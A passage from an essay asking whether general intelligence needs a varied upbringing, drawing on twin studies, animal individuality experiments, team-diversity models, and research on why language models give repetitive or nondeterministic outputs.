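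Adoption changes more of a child's surroundings than an extra year of school does. The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler and colleagues studied 436 sets of Swedish brothers in which one brother grew up with his biological parents and another with adoptive parents. The men took the military's standard IQ test at 18 to 20. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* reports that the adoptive parents' education predicted the IQ of the sons they raised. Comparing brothers addresses the possibility that adoption agencies placed the children of educated parents with educated couples, because the brother raised at home came from the same family. It doesn't account for the parents' reasons for giving up one son and keeping the other.

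### How twin studies divide variation

Twin studies estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people in a given population that is associated with genetic differences. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds share a home if they grow up together, so any extra resemblance between identical twins should come from their greater genetic similarity.

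Suppose the IQs of identical twins correlate at 0.85 and those of fraternal twins at 0.60 (invented figures). Let A be the share of variation due to genes, C the share due to the surroundings that twins have in common, and E the rest. Then:

identical twins: A + C = 0.85

fraternal twins: ½A + C = 0.60

Subtracting the second line from the first gives ½A = 0.25, so heritability is 2 × (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.50. The shared environment C is 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35, and E is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. E includes everything that makes twins in the same home differ, such as an illness, a different teacher, test errors, or the chance events in development that make even genetically identical animals differ.

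Real figures are close to these. *Thinking positively* reports correlations of 0.80 and 0.51 in a large sample of twins, which give a heritability of 0.58, a shared environment of 0.22 and a remainder of 0.20. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* mentions an earlier twin study that attributed about 25% of the variation in cognitive abilities to shared environment.

The method assumes that identical twins do not have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins in any way that affects their scores. If teachers treat identical twins more alike and this brings their scores closer, the calculation counts the effect as genetic. The method also assumes that fraternal twins share only half of the relevant genes. When people with similar IQs have children together, fraternal twins share more than half, so the method underestimates heritability and overestimates the effect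 of the shared home. A third assumption is that the effects of genes add up. If they depended heavily on particular combinations of genes, the correlation between identical twins could be more than twice that between fraternal twins, which it isn't in the sample above.

It also assumes that genes and surroundings work separately, which is probably its least realistic assumption. A girl who finds reading easy borrows more books and learns words from them. Her identical twin probably does the same, so what both girls learn from the books is counted under A. Surroundings can also change the relative size of the terms. In a sample of British twins, *Socioeconomic Status (SES) and Children's Intelligence (IQ)* found that a family's status changed the size of the environmental effect on IQ, but not the size of the genetic effect.

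Finally, the result applies only to the population the twins came from. *Genetic and environmental variation in educational attainment* pooled data on how far 193,518 twins from 16 countries had gone in education. Heritability was 0.44 for those born between 1900 and 1949 and 0.38 for those born between 1950 and 1989. Access to schools and universities changed over that time, while genes are unlikely to have changed much.

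### Twins who grew up apart

The correlation between identical twins raised in unrelated homes is itself an estimate of heritability, because the twins share their genes and little else. The best-known study of this kind began in Minnesota in 1979 and brought in more than 100 sets of separated twins or triplets for a week of tests. The psychologist Thomas Bouchard (not the Bouchard who criticizes AI scaling) and his colleagues reported in *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990) that about 70% of the variation in IQ was associated with genetic variation. The identical twins were on average 0.3 years old when they were separated and 30.3 when they were reunited, according to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Special Mental Abilities* (Bouchard, Segal and Lykken, 1990).

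The 1990 paper concentrated on 56 sets of identical twins and left out the IQ correlation for 30 sets of fraternal twins, citing lack of space and the smaller sample. Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart*, objects that the fraternal twins were the control group. Separated twins of both kinds are the same age and grow up in the same period, often in homes that an adoption agency would approve of. These shared conditions could make them alike whatever their genes, and researchers use the fraternal twins to judge by how much. Joseph writes that when the researchers later published correlations for nearly the whole sample, the difference between identical and fraternal twins was not statistically significant.

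That weakens the Minnesota result but doesn't overturn it. Suppose the true correlations were 0.70 for identical twins and 0.35 for fraternal twins, as we would expect if genes explained 70% of the variation. With 56 identical and 30 fraternal pairs, a standard test would miss the difference a little over 40% of the time. The lack of a significant difference is therefore mostly a reason to rely less on this study and more on the much larger studies of twins who grew up together.

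In 2025 Jared Horvath and Katie Fabricant published an analysis in *Acta Psychologica* of 87 pairs of separated identical twins. They took the pairs from a century of published studies and sorted them by how different their schooling had been. PsyPost's *Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling* reports that pairs with similar schooling had IQs nearly as close as those of identical twins raised together. Pairs with very different schooling were about as far apart as strangers, with a gap of roughly 15 points according to ScienceAlert's *Identical Twins Can Have Significant IQ Differences, Shock Study Reveals*. Beautiful Minds' *Schooling impacts IQ* gives the usual average gaps as 6 points for identical twins who grow up together, 12 for other siblings and 16.9 for strangers.

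Gaps and correlations are two ways to describe the same thing. If IQs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, the average gap between two people whose scores correlate at r is

average gap = 16.9 × √(1 − r)

A gap of 12 points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.50, and a gap of 6 points to about 0.87. The Minnesota figure of 70% would mean a gap of 9.3 points, while a gap of 15 points implies a correlation of only about 0.2. So the new figure looks very different from the old one.

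However, it comes from just ten pairs, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 8 and 22 points, a range that includes 9.3. The differences in schooling also weren't random. If one twin was quicker as a child, for instance because the other had been ill, the quicker one may have stayed at school longer for that reason. Large gaps also occur between identical twins who grow up together. *Genome-Wide DNA Methylation and Gene Expression Analyses of Monozygotic Twins* selected 17 pairs with gaps of at least 15 points from a Japanese collection of 240.

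Still, the direction of the result is believable. If each year of school adds between 1 and 5 points, a twin with five more years than the other could score 5 to 25 points higher from schooling alone, assuming the yearly gains add up, which is uncertain. The ten pairs are better read as an illustration of the schooling studies than as independent evidence against heritability.

### High heritability and the need for an upbringing

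Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is due to genetic differences, so it does not show how much intelligence depends on experiences that everyone shares. Nearly every child in a twin study has heard people talk since birth, so hearing speech explains almost none of the variation in the twins' vocabulary, although a child who never heard any would have no vocabulary. An AI researcher therefore cannot safely ignore upbringing, even if genes account for 50% or 70% of the variation in IQ.

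The Bucharest figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that growing up in an institution really does cost 26 points, and that it happens to a fraction p of the population, regardless of genes. The variance it adds to IQ scores is

26² × p × (1 − p)

The variance among everyone else is 15², or 225. If one child in 1,000 grows up in an institution, that adds about 0.7, or 0.3% of the total, which would barely affect a twin study's results. If one child in ten does, the same harm to each child adds about 61, or more than a fifth of the total, and heritability falls accordingly.

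Average scores can also change without affecting twin correlations. If a new school system raised every child's score by ten points, the differences between children's scores would stay the same, and so would every twin correlation. High heritability is therefore compatible with schooling having a large effect, and with ability depending completely on having some upbringing.

### Adequate and varied upbringings

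On the history reading, this evidence supports premise 1 for humans. A human brain needs responsive adults, language and things to look at to develop normally, which Nelson calls an "expectable" environment. But this shows that children need an adequate upbringing, and the premise is that they need a varied one. To test that, a study would have to compare children who all had good care but differed in how many places, people and problems they encountered. None of the studies above separated variety from the rest of a child's care.

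The twin results count mildly against a strong version of the claim that intelligence needs a varied upbringing. Ordinary families differ a lot in how much they travel, talk and read, yet the entire environment that twins in one home share accounts for perhaps a quarter of the variation in ability. Variety could still matter through experiences that twins don't share, or almost every ordinary home may already provide enough of it that more makes little difference.

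IQ is also an awkward measure for a claim about *general* intelligence. A score ranks a person against other people, so it can show that deprivation lowers someone's rank but not what makes human ability general. A young man from the Bucharest institutions who scores 65 may still speak Romanian, recognize his friends and learn his way around a city. Deprivation has harmed him greatly, but he can still do many different kinds of things, and most definitions of AGI refer to this breadth.

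The trials and twin studies concern human brains, which evolved among caring adults, so they can't show whether a machine built differently would need the same conditions.

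## Why individuals differ, and whether general intelligence requires it

Identical twins who grow up together still differ in IQ, and twin studies don't show why. If the upbringing claim is about individuality, different experiences should explain these differences, and a machine without a varied past would have nothing to make it an individual. Biologists can test this more strictly in animals than in people, because they can keep genes and surroundings nearly constant and see whether the animals still develop individual differences.

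### Mice in one enclosure

Freund and colleagues published the best-known test in 2013, and Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints it with notes. They put 40 female mice from one inbred strain, all four weeks old, into a large enclosure with several levels, tubes and nesting boxes, and left them there for three months. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went. The team measured how evenly a mouse covered the territory. If pᵢ is the share of its time that a mouse spends at antenna i, then

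roaming entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A mouse that stays at one antenna scores zero, and a mouse that divides its time equally among all 20 gets the highest possible score. A mouse that runs back and forth all night in one corner scores very low.

The researchers kept a running total of each mouse's score over four periods, and the variance between the totals grew by a factor of 22. That figure exaggerates how much the mice diverged. If every mouse had repeated its first score three more times, the totals would have ended up four times as far apart, and their variance would have grown by a factor of 4² = 16. A later experiment with 38 mice, *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, avoided this problem by averaging the scores within each period, and the differences between mice still increased. Some mice kept exploring widely while others cut back over the weeks.

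In the 2013 experiment, the mice that roamed more evenly also had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about 21% of the variation in new neurons (0.46² = 0.21). *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* leaves open to what extent the new neurons cause the differences in behaviour.

A defender of the upbringing claim can object that these mice did have varied upbringings. They shared an enclosure, but over the three months a mouse that spent its nights in the tubes had different experiences from one that stayed by the nest, and the mice also interacted with each other.

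### Fish that grew up alone

In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) removed most of those differences. They used the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose young are clones of their mother and need no parental care. Some of the young went into separate compartments the day they were born. Others first spent 7 or 28 days with three sisters. At seven weeks, each fish swam alone in a bare, round tank for a few minutes while a camera measured how far it went. This was done four times, two days apart.

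The researchers then calculated repeatability, the share of all the variation that comes from lasting differences between individuals:

repeatability = variance between fish / (variance between fish + variance within a fish)

This would be zero if each fish swam a random distance every time, and one if each fish always swam its own distance.

| Early life | Variance between fish | Variance within a fish | Repeatability |
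|---|---|---|---|
| Alone from birth | 19.4 | 39.4 | 0.35 |
| 7 days in company | 18.0 | 30.9 | 0.35 |
| 28 days in company | 11.4 | 26.2 | 0.29 |

(The model estimates each column separately, so the last differs slightly from the value the other two imply.) Fish that had never met another fish were about as individual as those with a month of company. With about 30 fish in each group, the estimates are rough, and the plausible range for the isolated fish is 0.13 to 0.52. Company could still have a moderate effect, but the experiment makes it very unlikely that individuality depends on it.

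Two later experiments tracked such fish from birth. For *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) photographed 26 fish every three seconds of the day for ten weeks. The repeatability of swimming speed was already 0.65 on the first day, and a fish's speed in its first week predicted its speed in the tenth. For *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) followed 107 fish for four weeks and exposed some of them to a predator's scent in the water. These fish swam more slowly and hid more, but differed from one another about as much as the fish in ordinary water did.

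The two experiments differ on when individuality begins. Gallagher and colleagues found that the repeatability of speed stayed below 0.2 until after the third week. They suspect that using more mothers let them separate differences between mothers from differences between individual fish. Differences between mothers explained 66% of the variation in speed but only 2% of the variation in hiding. A mother's behaviour didn't predict her offspring's, so her effect on speed may come from hormones or from what she supplied to the eggs. Gallagher and colleagues conclude that individuality starts before birth. The mothers' effect makes that plausible for speed, but the evidence for hiding is weaker because those differences were small at first and grew over the weeks, as they also would if small accidents after birth had caused them.

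### How chance gets into a brain

In *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020) traced one difference between individuals to its source. They let fruit flies walk between two black stripes on opposite sides of an arena. A ring of water kept the flies from reaching either stripe. Some flies walked almost straight from one side to the other, and some wandered. The researchers measured how far each fly strayed from the straight line, and a fly's scores on different days correlated at about 0.75. When they bred from the straightest walkers and from the flies that wandered most, the two sets of offspring did not differ, so the flies had not inherited the trait.

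They had acquired it as their brains grew. A small group of neurons connects the two halves of the fly's visual system, and this wiring is more lopsided in some flies than in others. Among 103 flies, those with more lopsided wiring tended to take straighter paths. The correlation was −0.67, which accounts for about 45% of the variation. Silencing the neurons abolished the correlation, and increasing the asymmetry was enough to improve a fly's aim. The fly study is stronger than the mouse study in one respect, because it shows that the difference in the brain causes the difference in behaviour.

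The lopsidedness arises by chance. Each of these neurons sends its fibre to one of two areas, and neighbouring cells inhibit each other during this process, so a tiny random lead can determine which area each cell's fibre reaches. Because the genes specify a process with a random element, two brains built from the same genes will differ. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila*, which drew on images of more than 6,000 fly brains, describes an even larger anomaly, a brain with two copies of a neuron that normally occurs once on each side.

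In *What makes us different*, an article for general readers in TheScienceBreaker, Linneweber says he thinks it plausible that chance produces some human individuality, because human brains grow by the same cellular mechanisms as fly brains and also differ in shape. No one knows how much it produces, and the 45% figure for flies can't be used to estimate it.

### How small differences grow

Luck during growth might produce only slight differences, but an animal's own choices can enlarge them. Suppose that a mouse keeps choosing between a left and a right tunnel, and every visit makes that tunnel more familiar and so more attractive. After L visits to the left and R to the right, let

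P(left next time) = (L + 1) / (L + R + 2)

This is Laplace's rule again, applied to a habit instead of a prediction. Every mouse starts with a 50% chance of turning left. After 100 choices, all 101 possible totals from 0 to 100 left turns are equally likely, so the 21 totals from 40 to 60 would account for only about 21% of mice. If the mice had tossed a fair coin each time, about 96% would fall in that range. Each visit changes the odds less than the one before, so a mouse settles into its habit. The example is invented, but it shows how animals with the same genes, rule and tunnels can develop lasting and quite different habits.

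Competition can have the same effect. Michigan Public (2025) describes an experiment in which the biologists Matthew Zipple and Michael Sheehan watched genetically identical mice. Male mice compete hard for resources, but females don't. A male that happens to win an early fight over food grows bigger and is more likely to win the next one. The males soon divided into those with access to resources and those without, while early luck mattered much less for the females. This doesn't contradict the results from Bierbach's fish, which had as much food as they wanted and so had less to gain from winning.

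Upbringing still matters in some of these animals. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* found that differences in how mouse mothers cared for their pups went along with differences in the pups' behaviour, although the animals were genetically alike. Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, compared 40 mice in a rich enclosure with as many in standard cages and found more variety in the rich enclosure, but only in some traits. A varied upbringing can therefore add to individuality. The fish and flies became individuals without one, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that individuality has to come from there. (All these experiments measured movement, hiding and the like, so they bear on what makes animals differ and say very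 little about intelligence.)

### Differences between individuals and within one

Bierbach's table also includes how much one individual varies when it repeats an activity, a measurement that the restart argument requires but seldom includes. For the isolated fish, the variance within a fish was about twice the variance between fish. A fish's second swim poorly predicted its third, even though some fish were reliably more active than others.

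People have both kinds of variation too. Gallagher and colleagues mention that a person's walking speed is highly consistent, while the decision when to cross a street depends on the traffic. But traffic is an input, and a machine given a different input will also do something different. A comparable test would need a person to face exactly the same street in exactly the same state of mind, which nobody can arrange. Even the fish changed between tests, swimming further each time, perhaps because they were getting used to the tank. By the fourth test, this trend was larger than the typical difference between one fish and another. No animal ever returns to exactly the state it was in before, so nobody has tested the belief that a person who did would act differently.

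Machines can also have one kind of variation without the other. Two copies of an assistant that chooses its words by sampling may answer the same question differently, but neither has a lasting manner, and over many questions their repeatability would be zero. Random sampling would therefore address the complaint that the machine repeats itself, but not the complaint about individuality. Two separately trained models that never sample would have lasting differences, but each would still repeat itself.

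### Whether a general mind has to be an individual

Critics of the individuality reading can accept all of this and reply that generality is about what one agent can do, while individuality describes a population, since variance between fish can't be calculated from a single fish. If an epidemic killed everyone except one woman, there would be no differences between people, but she could still cook, grieve, mend a pump and learn to fly a plane from the manual. She also would not become less intelligent if someone copied her atom by atom, like the violinist.

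General intelligence and variety among individuals can each occur without the other. A chess program, a program that reads X-rays and a program that routes parcels differ from one another far more than any two people do, but none of them is generally intelligent.

The defender might answer that the woman got her abilities from a varied society, which taught her the language in the manual. That's true, but it is a claim about her past, so it returns the argument to the history reading. A better answer is that sameness is a symptom of a failure to learn. Freund's mice became more different from one another while their brains kept changing, so if copies of a machine have very different experiences and remain exactly alike, they have presumably learned nothing lasting from those experiences. This inference is fair, but it is evidence of a lack of continual learning, and someone who thinks AGI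 requires continual learning can say so without mentioning individuality.

### Teams of identical solvers

The case for variety is stronger when it comes to what a group can do. Lu Hong and Scott Page, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), compared teams drawn at random from a large pool with teams of the pool's best individual performers. According to The University Record's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*, the random teams did better on average in simulations with teams of 10, 20 and 40.

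A small invented example shows how that can happen. Nine possible solutions to a problem lie in a row, each with a value:

| Solution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 20 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 80 | 50 | 35 | 90 |

Everyone starts at solution 1 and moves only to a better one. Ann checks the solutions one and three places ahead, so she jumps to solution 4, with a value of 60, and gets stuck. Ben checks only the solution two places ahead and gets stuck at solution 3, with a value of 40. Ann is the better solver, but a second Ann would get stuck where the first one did. Ben can move from solution 4 to 6, and from there Ann can reach 9, with a value of 90. The top performers in a large pool tend to use similar methods, as two Anns would, so adding more of them to a team helps little.

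Hong and Page also proved a theorem with demanding conditions. The problem must be hard enough that no solver always finds the best answer. For every answer short of the best, the pool must contain someone who can improve on it. The solvers must agree on which of two answers is better, and both the pool and the team must be large. Under these conditions, the random team always finds the best solution and agrees on it unanimously, unlike many real committees. Much of this conclusion is already in the assumptions, because a team that always includes someone able to improve the current answer can't get stuck.

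The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and their paper an example of the misuse of mathematics. A reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), rejects her mathematical objections as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but accepts that she was right to draw attention to the role of randomization. Hong and Page's result depends on the variety of methods that a random draw from a large pool tends to bring in. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reran the models and concluded more modestly that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. That seems right. The example of Ann and Ben proves that a weaker solver can be worth more to a team than a second copy of the best one, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

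The result also supports the upbringing claim less than it first appears to. University of Michigan News' *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains that "diversity" in the study meant different ways of representing and attacking a problem, not necessarily differences in age, race or life experience. People may learn different methods through a varied life, but they may also learn them from different textbooks.

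None of these papers studied a workforce of identical AI copies, but the model implies that ten copies working on one problem from the same starting point, in the same way, would achieve no more than one. This is a disadvantage in research, because if one copy can't see a mistake, the nine checking its work will probably miss it too. The disadvantage disappears if the ten copies have unrelated jobs, and it shrinks if their employer gives them different instructions, material or starting points.

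It also depends on how much a single copy can do. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes a group's gains to combinations of its members' tools, but one solver can have several tools. If Ann also learns to look two places ahead, she reaches solution 9 without Ben. The more general each copy is, the less it should need colleagues who think differently, though even a very capable copy will have some blind spots, which all the other copies will share.

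## What an AI system produces when it is started afresh

Copies of a model that share their blind spots might still phrase their answers differently. Under Premise 2, this could not happen, because a machine restarted from the same stored state would repeat itself. Whether a language model repeats itself depends on how the software chooses each word and on a few settings the operator controls.

### How the software chooses a word

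A language model writes in a loop, and Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through one turn of it. The software first cuts the context into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network then computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, the software chooses one token, and that token joins the context for the next turn. (From here on, "word" will do for "token".)

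If zᵢ is the score of word i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where exp(x) is 2.718… to the power x, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more random when it is high and less random when it is low.

Suppose the woman asks for her chickpea recipe and only three words could begin the answer: "Try" with a score of 2, "Here" with 1 and "How" with 0. At T = 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probability of "Try" is 7.39/11.11, or about 0.665. The probability that ten fresh starts all begin with "Try" is 0.665¹⁰, or about 1.7%, and the probability that all ten begin with the same other word is negligible.

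| Temperature | "Try" | "Here" | "How" | Chance that ten fresh starts agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 24% |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 83% |

As T approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring word approaches 1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks that word directly.

Operators can also cut off unlikely words with a setting called top-p. When it is set to 0.9, the software keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9, and drops the rest. At T = 1, "Try" and "Here" together reach 0.91, so no answer would begin with "How".

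Two fresh starts become more likely to differ with each word after the first. If an answer has 100 words, and at each one the top word has a probability of 0.99 and a single rival has the rest, they agree on any one word with a probability of 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802, and on all 100 with a probability of 0.9802¹⁰⁰, or about 14%. Many words in real answers are far less certain than that. Answers can also diverge in many ways, since Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different 20-token sequences.

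A chat assistant that samples its words will rarely repeat a long answer exactly. But the random numbers it uses, the r in F(W, C, r), normally come from an ordinary calculation that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a sampled run is reproducible if the operator fixes the seed, the weights, the context and the details of the arithmetic. The details of the arithmetic are harder to fix than they might seem.

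### Why outputs differ even at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, a language model generates text without random sampling, so the same weights and context should produce the same text. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) states that the process "is, or should be, deterministic".

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

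The differences begin with rounding. A computer that keeps only three digits has to store 1,253.4, the sum of 1,230 and 23.4, as 1,250. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem, and it makes the order of additions matter:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to an enormous number. In the second, the enormous numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Computing the scores for the next word takes a vast number of additions, so doing them in a different order can change the scores slightly.

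The order of the additions changes mostly because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the service is, and the software splits up its additions differently for different sizes. The woman's recipe can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that a graphics chip does many calculations at once and they finish unpredictably, because the same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave exactly the same result every time. *LLM-42* (2026) also attributes the changing order to batch size, and adds that the small errors carry over from layer to layer of the network and from word to word.

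These errors are tiny. In a test on competition mathematics in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the probability of the top word varied by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 of a percentage point in a coarse number format, and by several times less in a finer one. At temperature zero, such an error changes nothing when the top word has a probability of 0.95, but it can reverse the order of two words that are almost tied, and the software then picks the other word. After that, the two runs have different contexts and may never produce the same text again. For sampling, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise found that the effect was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

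Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the fix, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two versions of the fix. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang, a program for running language models, can now run deterministically using methods that build on this work.

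So an operator can make a model repeat its answers exactly by choosing a setting that slows it down, but a customer usually can't, because a seed doesn't control how someone else's server batches requests. Repetition is harder still for an agent, a system that uses a model to search, run code or take other actions. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-support agent given the same message might ask a question in one run, look up the account in another and pass the case to a person in a third. Even if the operator fixes everything inside the machine, the account may have changed between runs.

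### The same idea in different words

Both birthplaces in the Feynman test are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Eighty texts can differ and still tell a reader much the same thing. The critic has better evidence for sameness in this loose sense.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended questions and requests from real chatbot conversations. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 language models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, so sampling had a fair chance to produce varied answers.

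To compare the answers, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. If a and b are two such lists, their similarity is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. In 79% of cases, a case being one model with one request, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to different requests, paired at random, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

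Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". This match gives some reason to doubt that separately trained models will be distinct individuals. Two models in the Qwen family gave exactly the same motto for a page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". That is less surprising, because related models probably share much of their training. Jiang and colleagues mention shared or machine-written training data as possible causes of the similarity but did not test them.

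The best-known result comes from the request for a metaphor about time. The researchers plotted the 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional map and saw two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

### How strong the evidence of sameness is

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, some vocabulary and a format, whoever writes them. A better comparison is between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. In Jiang's data, such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the critics identified different ideas, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8.

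That makes a score of 0.8 much less striking, though still notable. In one of Jiang's tests, 61.2% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, which is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some real convergence remains. They also found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model in their own set of 15 models, which included several released in 2026, so the problem persisted in newer models.

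The critics then used a language model instead of embeddings to identify what time was compared to in 750 answers, 50 from each of the 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in only 13.6%. Some answers gave several metaphors. Of the 617 that gave only one, 85.1% used the river, so two of these picked at random would both use it about 72% of the time. In the part of Jiang's data that the critics obtained, the river's share was even higher, at 90.2%. The two groups on the map therefore described the answers poorly, but one common metaphor and a scattering of rare ones is hardly more varied than two groups would be. Time does exaggerate the problem, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics the critics tried.

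Neither group could say how often people would choose the river. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people asked to complete "as busy as a …" would also mostly give the same answer. Schaeffer's group collected a few answers from paid volunteers online but didn't use them because it suspected that most came from language models. Without a human comparison, the evidence shows that models keep returning to the same idea, but not that they do so more than people do.

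### Where the variety goes

A base model, which has completed only its main training on text, gives more varied answers than the assistant a company later makes from it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced this loss of variety through Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a copy from every stage of training. At each stage, the researchers sampled 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, from arithmetic to story writing, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

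The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 go through three further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it makes attempts and gets a reward for the good ones. A third version, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the variety of meaning after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

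| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

On story writing, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A user who compared two of its stories phrase by phrase would see many differences and could easily miss that the stories were alike in meaning.

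Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. The base model solved 56% of a set of school arithmetic problems on the first attempt and Think solved 93%, and correct answers to the same problem naturally resemble each other. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured how much of the narrowing remained among correct answers alone. The share was 83% on a test of following instructions, 57 to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another. In creative writing, where no answer is simply correct, training made the stories more alike, but a judge model chose Think's and Instruct's stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

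Answers from the same model tend to share the same mistakes, as two Anns on a team would. Taking the most common of 16 answers to the arithmetic problems raised the base model's score by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think had little room to improve. But on a test built around popular misconceptions, the vote lowered every model's score, because when most of a model's answers repeat a misconception, the vote discards its better ones.

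These results also bear on the upbringing claim. All three versions of Olmo 3 come from one base model and none had a childhood, so the lack of a childhood can't explain why only two of them lost most of their variety. A narrow education might explain it, since Think's example answers came from just two other models. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model and learned from examples with a wider range of sources. It regained a median of 40% of the lost variety, although some of that may come from retraining itself. The two versions still ended up almost equally narrow, so the wider range of examples delayed the loss but didn't prevent it.

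The problem may be worse in larger models. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had models from two families write stories beginning "Once upon a time", and a judge model labelled each story's setting, genre, main character's name and five other features. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but the trend reversed in the finished assistants, apparently because a larger model imitates a narrow set of examples more closely. The largest of these models had about 70 billion parameters (weights), and both families date from 2024 or so, so it is risky to extend the trend to the biggest systems of 2026.

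### Attempts to restore variety

Changing how the software samples has not helped much so far. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a method that drops words much less likely than the top word and so allows a higher temperature, in this case 2. Near-copies became rarer, but 61.2% of pairs in this test still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p probably doesn't increase variety, judging by human ratings its inventors collected, so its failure is no evidence that other simple remedies would fail.

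They tried one themselves by rewording the request. The most effective of five versions told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. By one measure, the number of independent directions in which the answers varied rose from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model, and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all 15 models together. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Rewording seems to make the most common idea less dominant without adding many new ones. Nobody checked whether the metaphors were still good.

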